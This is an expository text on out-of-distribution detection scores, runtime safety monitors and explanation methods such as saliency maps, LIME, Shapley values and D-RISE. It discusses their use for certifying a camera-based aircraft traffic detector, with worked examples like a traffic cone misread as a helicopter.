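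The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, where a low value counts as unusual. The energy score uses the raw scores vₖ instead:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Raw scores of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give a top probability of 0.67, but their energies are −2.4 and −12.4. Familiar images tend to produce large raw scores and therefore low energies, so a higher energy suggests a more unusual image.

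Other scores use the features z that the network computes before its last layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ from the training images. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance adjusts the score for how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 10 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but 100 in a direction where it is 1.

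The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training image. It does not assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the aircraft has to store the training features on board. A million tiles with 1,000 features each come to a billion numbers, ten times the number of weights in the detector.

A density model is a separate network that learns, without labels, to estimate how probable an image is. A low p(x) counts as unusual.

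### Why the scores fail

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, x). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that these networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing number t eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. In that region, the raw score for class k is aₖt + bₖ, so the gap between two classes usually keeps growing with t. With two classes and a gap of 0.2t, the confidence is 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. The energy score has the same fault, because it falls as the largest raw score grows.

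Pixel values have limits, so a camera image cannot push a network's confidence arbitrarily high, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Hein and colleagues also reduced overconfidence far from the training data by training networks to give low confidence there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that dominates the others far from the data. Both methods are better suited to inputs that resemble nothing in the training set, such as noise from a broken camera, than to an unfamiliar drone in an ordinary sky.

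Density models have a different problem. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that models trained on one set of photographs could rate images from a quite different set as more probable. One reason this can happen is that the most probable single image need not look like a typical one. Suppose each of a tile's 786,432 values were independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable tile would have every value at 0, so a failed camera that produced uniform grey would get the best possible score, even though almost all samples would lie about 887 units away from that tile.

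A better density model can be a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar values perfectly flags extreme values on both sides and has an AUC of 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits them badly, but it flags only high values and has an AUC of 0.92. Detection depends on the ratio between the unfamiliar and familiar densities, and p(x) estimates only the familiar density.

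Scores based on distances between features fail under feature collapse, because the features of unfamiliar images end up close to those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537.

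To prevent collapse, developers can require that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with 0 < a < b

Spectral normalisation is one way to pursue this. Valentin considers two others: a gradient penalty, which makes training unstable, and reversible networks, which are restrictive and slow. The distance between inputs should also reflect their meaning, which is hard to define. Adding a 20-pixel aircraft barely changes a tile when distance is measured in pixels, so the rule would allow the tile's features to stay almost the same.

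### A camera on the runway

Valentin's main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from one camera image. It must work within 10 metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of the runway's direction, and reject images from outside those limits. If the aircraft is 12 metres from the centreline and the features collapse, the network might report a plausible 9 metres.

To test for this, developers remove the images with the largest and smallest 10% of offsets. If the offsets are evenly spread, these are the images more than 8 metres from the centreline. The developers then retrain the network and find the interval that contains 98% of its outputs on the remaining images. At most 2% of its outputs on the removed images may fall inside that interval.

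A second test covers new combinations of familiar values. Developers remove training images that combine, for example, an offset near 5 metres with an angle near 10 degrees. They then retrain the model and compare its performance on those images with its performance on an ordinary test. Valentin's sample code repeats this for 20 combinations and allows a 10% drop in performance.

The thesis also proposes defining "in-distribution" by whether the output is reliable. An image qualifies if a true answer exists, the stated uncertainty is right, and retrained copies of the network give similar answers. A picture of a cat fails the first condition because it has no runway offset, but the eagle image could meet all three.

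As with any ensemble, the copies can agree and still be wrong. For instance, if the last step levels off at 1, every copy may output 1 for an extreme input. Valentin conjectures that combining networks with different designs would help, but concedes that experiments can do little more than check this on the training and validation data.

### Results on easy and hard test sets

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides unfamiliar datasets into near sets, which resemble the training data, and far sets, which differ greatly from it (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). The boundary is partly a convention, since OpenOOD counts iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far from ImageNet, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists it as near.

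*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) collects results for about 20 methods on ImageNet. The AUCs below are averages over the far (easy) and near (hard) sets for two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. Activation shaping removes and rescales some of the network's features before computing a score.

| Score | ResNet-50, easy | ResNet-50, hard | Transformer, easy | Transformer, hard |
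|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Activation shaping | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Activation shaping is the best of these methods on ResNet-50 but little better than guessing on the transformer. Newer methods still do much worse on hard sets than on easy ones. For example, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares images with text descriptions, reached 0.97 on an easy set of textures and 0.84 on a hard set.

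How a network was trained also affects how well unfamiliar inputs can be detected. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly above that. No score was best in every case. An applicant who retrains the aircraft detector to make it more accurate therefore has to test the detector's monitor again.

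Published gains can also come from tuning on the wrong data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear score to networks' features using examples of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.95 when the test used other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, but 0.75 when the test images came from a dataset not used in the fitting. A score that required no fitting reached 0.81. This supports Valentin's rule that developers should build the monitor without labelled OOD data, although Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm.

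### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. Feature distances measure whether an image's features are unusual, and softmax scores measure the network's uncertainty among the known classes, but neither shows whether the image came from a different distribution. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

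Li and colleagues agree that larger models help by learning richer features. But even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on a hard set. Ensembles and Bayesian methods are another option, but their epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, and in one experiment detection of unfamiliar classes got worse with more training data.

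In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) regards the criticism as complementary to a more fixable problem, badly built tests. In one document benchmark, a class labelled as unfamiliar was in the training data. A detector's AUC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed that class from training.

Valentin's definition supports a stronger reply when the detector is used as a safety monitor. A pilot needs to know whether the output is reliable, so a warning about an ambiguous speck is useful even if the image comes from a familiar distribution. But this does not help when the network is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. When they used scores based on the networks' outputs, they also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

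In an experiment by Li and colleagues, training a network to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. They therefore advise developers to decide whether a model should cope with a change or flag it. The aircraft detector, for example, should cope with haze inside the ODD.

### From flagged frames to useful warnings

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. At ten frames a second, that makes

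0.05 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor flags 40% of those, only about 14 of the hour's 1,812 alarms are correct. If the monitor instead scored each of the roughly 46 tiles in a frame separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate per tile and independent errors, 91% of ordinary frames would contain at least one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to one every ten hours would mean wrongly flagging only one frame in 360,000.

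The software could filter over time, warning the pilot only after five flagged frames in a row, but this may still produce many false warnings because flagged frames tend to come in runs. If the frames were independent, five in a row would be flagged by chance with probability 0.05⁵, or about once every 90 hours. But whatever makes one frame look unusual, such as a reflection on the lens, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the 1,800 flagged frames come in episodes of three seconds, there are 60 episodes an hour, and each one triggers a false warning.

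A longer filter would remove these episodes but delay genuine warnings. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each get 370 metres closer in three seconds. Developers have to measure false warnings on continuous recordings from many flights, because shuffled frames would hide the episodes.

### What a monitor can take over

The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. One option is to fall back on a conventional sensor, such as a receiver for other aircraft's radio position reports, but such a receiver misses aircraft that do not transmit. Another is to enter a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a car often can, so the closest equivalent for the traffic detector is to mark its display as unavailable. The remaining option is to warn the pilot to search the sky by eye, which works only if the warning comes early enough. Hodge and colleagues add that developers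 should plan how to assess each alert and correct its cause, and that the system should log any violation of the assumptions in its safety case.

The monitor and the fallback have to be independent of the fault they guard against. A monitor that uses the detector's features will miss an unfamiliar aircraft if those features have collapsed. A separate network avoids that fault but still depends on the same camera. A conventional program can enforce the ODD's limits on time and height without the camera, using a clock and an altimeter. Separate processors and power supplies prevent one hardware failure from disabling both the detector and its monitor.

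ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, recommends placing a learned model inside a "safety cage" of this general kind. The idea is older than deep learning, and the handbook cites a 1991 paper on a "safety bag" in a railway interlocking system. The handbook excludes software in the most critical category, even if it has a cage.

Adding a monitor shifts much of the burden of proof to showing that the monitor works. According to Cima and colleagues, guaranteeing performance on new data requires checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. If the monitor fails to detect a shift, the guarantee no longer applies.

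Adding a monitor does not by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. If the safety assessment allows one error without a warning in 100,000 encounters, developers need about 300,000 encounters to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, whether they measure how many errors the monitor catches or test the detector and monitor together.

A monitor therefore reduces the testing only if developers have other grounds for trusting it, such as simple code that they can trace to written requirements. A check on altitude or time of day can meet this condition. A monitor that recognises when the detector has overlooked an aircraft would probably have to be a neural network itself, and would need the same kinds of evidence as the detector.

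## How explanations of a network's decision are computed

A monitor can flag an unusual image, but a developer who wants to correct the network's mistake also needs to know what in the image caused it. Most explanation methods divide the network's output among parts of the image and draw the result as a heat map. Others test for concepts, alter the image or retrieve training examples.

### The traffic cone

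During Daedalean's joint project with EASA, a network trained to detect aircraft reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a triangular part that Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* calls a rotor pylon. Cima and colleagues point out that the pylon resembles a cone, but they do not show that the resemblance caused the error. The cone's colour may have mattered, or the tarmac around it, since parked helicopters also stand on tarmac.

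### Who needs an explanation

The right explanation depends on how much time and expertise a person has.

| Person | Time | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days | The cause of an error, and whether it affects other images |
| Assessor | Weeks | Evidence that detections depend on the aircraft throughout the ODD |
| Pilot | Seconds | A reason to trust or doubt the traffic on the display |
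| Accident investigator | Months | The cause of one output on one flight |

A heat map is of little use to a pilot. Cima and colleagues suggest showing a magnified piece of the camera image, so that the pilot can see whether it contains an aircraft. They also suggest colouring each point on a track according to whether the network detected it or the software extrapolated it. These displays help the pilot decide what to do, although they don't explain the network's computation.

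An investigator can rerun the network only if the aircraft recorded the images the network received. Six 12-megapixel colour images a second take up about 780 gigabytes an hour without compression, and compression that alters the pixels could also alter the network's output.

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries. They concluded that explanations help developers find biases and failures but will probably contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information. Practitioners often chose SHAP, a program described below, because it was easy to use, even though they doubted its reliability.

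### Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient map requires the image x, the network's weights and one output to explain, such as the helicopter score f(x). The computer works backwards through the layers, as in training, but starts from the score and continues to the pixels, calculating ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ. The map is brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most.

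The effect of a tiny change can be misleading. Suppose a score depends on one feature through f(x) = min(x, 1), and x is 2. The feature has raised the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0, because a slightly different x would leave the score at 1. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, address this problem. The method starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and averages the gradients along a straight path to the real image:

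IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. For an image, the shares of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The explanation depends on the choice of baseline, which is easy to overlook. If the baseline is black, every black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a share of 0, however much the network relies on it. A distant aircraft is often a dark speck against a bright sky, so a black baseline would tend to attribute the decision to the sky. A white baseline would produce a different map of the same decision.

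Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it divides the score itself among the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant. The developer has to choose the rule for dividing it. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for detectors, warns that such maps can be noisy or unstable.

Grad-CAM stops at an intermediate layer, where the network has computed a stack of small feature maps A₁ to A_K. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

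heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ), where wₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

The map's resolution depends on the layer used to compute it, a choice that is easy to overlook. If a late layer divides a 512 by 512 pixel tile into a 16 by 16 grid, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. An aircraft that covers 20 pixels fills about 2% of one cell, so the map cannot separate it from the sky next to it. An earlier layer gives a finer map, but its features usually represent edges and textures rather than whole objects.

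### LIME and Shapley values

Other methods only require running the network on altered images, and the simplest of these is occlusion. Cima and colleagues moved a rectangle of the image's average colour across a picture of a helicopter and recorded the helicopter probability at each position. The probability was 0.91 at one position and 0.99 at another. The developer chooses the rectangle's size and colour.

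LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several parts at once. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, greys out random selections of them and records the score for each altered image z. It then fits a simple linear model g to the scores by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of superpixels in g small. The output is a short list of superpixels, each with a coefficient. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test on a classifier trained for the experiment on pictures in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

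Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff between cooperating players. The share of feature i is its average contribution when the features appear one at a time in random order. For n features, with S standing for any set that leaves out i, this is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Let feature A be the cone and feature B be the tarmac around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helicopter score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.4 with only the cone visible, 0.2 with only the tarmac visible and 0.9 with both visible.

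| Order of appearance | Cone adds | Tarmac adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cone first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Tarmac first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shares of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But a developer who saw only the 0.3 for tarmac might conclude that tarmac alone adds 0.3 to the network's output for "helicopter", when it adds only 0.1. The other 0.2 is half of an effect that occurs only when the cone and the tarmac appear together.

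LIME's coefficients for the same four scores depend on how it weights the images. If all four images get equal weight, the coefficients are also 0.5 and 0.3. If the image with both features hidden gets zero weight because it is least like the original, they are 0.7 and 0.5.

An image with 100 superpixels has about 10³⁰ combinations of them, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate Shapley values rather than calculate them exactly. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe SHAP's general-purpose version as computationally intensive, while a gradient-based version can handle hundreds of millions of points.

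Both LIME and Shapley values depend on how the developer divides the image and what replaces the hidden parts. A tile full of grey patches is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's scores for it may be unreliable. Redundant evidence is a further problem for Shapley values, as Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *PhaseWin*. If either of two patches is enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, each gets a share of only 0.4. With ten such patches, each would get 0.08, and none would stand out.

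### Concept tests and counterfactuals

A heat map that highlights the cone does not reveal whether its shape or its colour mattered. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, can address this. The developer collects images of a concept, such as triangles, along with random images, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of features, and the direction v that points towards the triangles represents the concept. For each helicopter image, with features z, the computer then calculates

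sensitivity = ∇f(z) · v

A positive value means that moving the features slightly towards "triangle" would raise the helicopter score. If the value is positive for 85 of 100 helicopter images, the TCAV score is 0.85. The developer repeats the test with directions learned from random images to check that the result is not due to chance.

A concept's direction depends on the images chosen to represent the concept, and this choice is easy to overlook. If most of the triangles in those images are orange, the direction may partly represent orange. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examined images that concept classifiers had wrongly accepted. The "building" classifier seemed to rely partly on sky, and the "car" classifier on roads and buildings. A concept's name is therefore weak evidence of what its direction represents.

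A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the output. For the cone, the computer would search for the image closest to the original in which the network no longer reports a helicopter. An unrestricted search often finds a faint pattern of noise, which people cannot interpret. Recent methods keep the altered image realistic by using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the changes to regions that matter to the decision and runs more than 30 times faster than the method it builds on.

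If the network stops reporting a helicopter when the cone loses its tip, the cone's shape probably matters. But many different changes may have the same effect, and which one the search finds depends on how the developer measures closeness. It also depends on the diffusion model, which may alter other things along with the tip.

### Tracing a decision to training images

Example-based explanations retrieve the training images whose features are closest to those of the image being explained. Cima and colleagues suggest using similar network states to distinguish systematic errors from isolated ones. Finding that the cone's nearest neighbours were all R66s would support the pylon theory. The results depend on which layer and distance measure the developer chooses, and a different layer may return pictures of tarmac instead.

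Similar images need not be the ones that caused the error. Influence functions estimate how the result would change if a training image had been absent. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from classical statistics to deep networks in 2017. For a training image z, one of n, removing it would change the loss on a test image x by about

(1/n) ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian, the curvature matrix used in the Laplace approximation. A model with one weight shows how rough the estimate can be. Suppose the weight w is fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(w − y)², so training sets it to their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would change the weight by −1, to 2. Retraining gives 1.5. The estimate improves when each example has less effect on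 the total.

For a deep network, developers have to approximate H, and the formula assumes that training reached a minimum, which it may not have done. They can check an important result by removing the R66 images, retraining several times with different random seeds and testing the cone again.

### Networks with explanations built in

The methods described so far explain a network after it has been trained. Developers can also design a network to base its decision on an intermediate result that people can inspect.

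A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored patterns called prototypes. In the version that Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2019, each prototype corresponds to a patch of a training image, so the network can display the patch that the cone matched, which might be an R66's pylon.

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, applied the idea to a detector that processes the whole image in one pass. At each location, the network computes a feature vector z and compares it with a learned prototype p for each class, scaled to length 1:

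S = σ(z · p + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

With z = (3, 1), p = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2, the match is σ(1) = 0.73. These match values are used as class scores and, averaged over several image scales, as a heat map. Average precision rose by 1.6% to 4.8% on three sets of dark or hazy images, so the built-in explanation did not reduce accuracy.

How much this design explains is debatable, because an ordinary final layer also multiplies features by a list of weights for each class and adds a constant. PIEDet's prototypes differ mainly in their scaling and in the extra training that keeps them distinct and responsive to objects. The prototypes are lists of numbers rather than image patches, so the map can show where a cone matched "helicopter" but not which part of a helicopter the cone resembled.

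In a concept bottleneck, the network first estimates concepts that people chose and then calculates the class from those estimates alone. Suppose the helicopter score is σ(5 × rotor + 2 × tail boom − 3), and the network gives the cone 0.9 for rotor and 0.1 for tail boom. The score is 0.85. If a developer corrects the rotor value to 0, the score drops to 0.06, so the wrong rotor estimate accounts for the error.

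The list of concepts is a choice that is easy to overlook, and people have to label the training images with those concepts. They could not do this for many of the aircraft detector's images, because a rotor is not visible on an aircraft 20 pixels in size. Cima and colleagues leave transparent models out of their analysis because they assume that simpler models could not perform well enough. Rudin argues that high-stakes applications should use interpretable models instead of explanations added afterwards.

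### What each method could reveal about the cone

| Explanation | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Whether the score depended on the cone or the tarmac | Whether the cone's shape or colour mattered |
| Concept test | Whether "triangle" raises helicopter scores | Any cause that nobody thought to test |
| Counterfactual | One change that removes the false report | Whether other changes would also remove it |
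| Similar or influential examples | Whether R66 images are behind the error | Which part of those images mattered |
| Prototype network | Which stored pattern the cone matched | Which property the two have in common |
| Concept bottleneck | Whether the network reported a rotor | What made it report one |

No row of the table establishes the cause of the error, but developers can use the results to design an experiment. They could photograph grey cones, orange boxes and ordinary cones on both tarmac and grass, then count how often the network reports a helicopter. If it still did so for grey cones on grass, neither the orange colour nor the tarmac would be necessary for the error.

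### Explaining detectors

A classifier gives one set of scores per image, but a detector gives many boxes, each with a position as well as a class. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which many later studies use as a baseline. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target box to explain.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of the image, hiding a random half of a coarse grid in each.
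3. Run the detector on every copy and find the box most similar to the target.
4. Add up the masks, weighting each by that similarity.

The similarity is the overlap of the two boxes, multiplied by the similarity of their class probabilities and by the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.36. Areas that are visible when the similarity is high appear bright on the map. The maps showed that detectors often use evidence outside the box, such as a tap when detecting a sink.

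D-RISE took 70 to 170 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. The usual grid of 16 by 16 cells is also too coarse for a distant aircraft, and a finer grid needs more masks. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) replaces the grid with masks that follow the outlines of image segments and tests the method on detectors for workspaces that people share with robots.

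*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds image regions one at a time instead of hiding them at random. The method divides the image into about 100 regions. At each step it adds the region that does most to make the target detectable from the visible regions alone and undetectable from the rest. Ranking all 100 requires scoring 5,050 candidate sets. The result depends on how the software divides the image, and using more regions gave better explanations but took longer.

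Chen and colleagues also applied the method to errors by Grounding DINO, a large detector that accepts text descriptions. They counted an explanation as successful if the detector gave the right answer when given only the selected regions. For everyday photographs, this worked for 69.7% of misclassified objects and 41.3% of missed ones, compared with 50.3% and 26.9% for D-RISE. When an explanation succeeded, hiding the rest of the image corrected the error, which suggests that something in the hidden part had interfered.

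Chen and colleagues justified adding regions one at a time with a theorem that guarantees a nearly optimal result if the scoring function is submodular, meaning that each region adds less to the score as the visible set grows. *PhaseWin*, which shares two authors with the earlier method, proves that this kind of scoring function cannot be submodular except in trivial cases. The guarantee therefore does not apply, although the method still works well in experiments. Gu and colleagues offer a different justification with its own assumptions, and a faster search whose computation grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square.

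*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) calculates Shapley values for combinations of patches, which can capture joint effects, such as that of the cone and the tarmac. In its own tests on Grounding DINO, its method did better than Chen and colleagues' method on every measure.

The fastest recent method reuses numbers the detector has already computed. In a detection transformer, each potential object has a query, a list of numbers that the network updates with information from the image using attention weights. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) combines these weights from several layers into a heat map for each detected object. The times below are for everyday photographs.

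| Method | Seconds per object |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (EIVE) | 0.04–0.08 |
| Gradient methods | 0.16–0.25 |
| D-RISE | 18–56 |

At six images a second, a computer has 0.17 seconds for each image, so only the first method could plausibly run in flight. This method relies on the unstated assumption that attention weights show how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. But earlier layers have already mixed information from across the image, so a query that draws on the aircraft's location may also pick up information about the water behind it.

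On one detector, the brightest point of the map was inside the labelled object in 99.6% of cases, compared with 75.1% for a gradient method designed for detectors. But a map can score well on this measure even if the network relied on the background. The comparison also covered only correct detections, so it is not evidence about false alarms such as the cone.

The same team trained detectors to concentrate their attention on labelled objects, which slightly improved average precision in most tests. Developers who do this can no longer treat a map centred on the aircraft as independent evidence that the network learned the right feature, because they trained the network to produce such a map.

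Explanations can also take the form of sentences. *VISLIX* (2025) includes one that attributes a false detection of a dog to a woman's hair, which might resemble a dog's face. The paper marks another explanation as obviously incorrect. The pylon theory also relies on a plausible resemblance and needs the same kind of checking. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead examines the internal features of a network that locates runways.

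The aircraft detector's most dangerous error is missing an aircraft. Most methods cannot explain this error because they need a box from the detector, and a missed aircraft has none. D-RISE and the search by Chen and colleagues can start from a box that a person supplies, so they can help a developer with labelled images or an investigator who knows where the other aircraft was, but not a pilot who sees an empty display and has no box to supply.

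## Whether explanations show what the network does

An explanation is useful for validation to the degree that it describes what the network computes, a property called faithfulness. A heat map that highlights the aircraft in an image can look reassuring even if the network relied on something else. Nobody knows the correct heat map for a network with 100 million weights, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the network or the image and check that the explanation responds as it should, or they train a network with a known fault and check whether the fault shows up in the explanation.

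### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map explaining a trained network's output should change if random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, gave nearly the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a network.

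With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several layers were randomized, but the correlation between the signed values of the maps before and after fell to about zero. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed the change.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in pictures of handwritten numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors.

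Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later disputed how much these tests reveal in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a picture of one digit on an empty background contains nothing else to highlight, so a random network and a trained one may both produce a map of the digit. They built a harder task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

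Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, while the zero covariance of random noise gives 0.005. A method that outputs noise therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights. A faithful method may also change less than expected. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, so the lake should stay dark on the map however random the upper layers are.

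Passing the test is therefore weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and infers that its maps highlight what the model sees, but noise would also pass. Failing is more informative, provided the images contain several things that the network could have used.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test changes the image instead of the network. It removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records the network's score as they are removed. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, so a small area under the score curve suggests a faithful map. The scores below are invented.

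| Share of image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Binder and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test that replaced patches of the image with blurred versions. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps and integrated gradients. The latter two had done better when the weights were randomised, so an applicant who could choose the test after seeing the results could justify either group of methods.

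Like LIME, a deletion test gives the network images with holes that its training images lacked, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels from the training images too and retraining the network. This avoids the problem, but the retrained network is not the one that will be used in flight. The aircraft detector's developers could make more realistic changes, such as painting over the aircraft with matching sky or replacing the water behind it with farmland.

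### When methods contradict each other

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words at the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked large image segments or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked segments almost identically (correlation 0.90), while two gradient methods ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001. On tables with few features, some of the agreement is expected by chance. With seven features, two random lists of the top five share 3.6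 features on average, an agreement of 71%.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another group of practitioners and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients measure the effect of the whole change from the baseline. Developers need to decide which effect they want to measure before they choose a method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes the amount of disagreement an adjustable part of training. This spares users confusion, but agreement produced by training is not evidence that the explanations are right.

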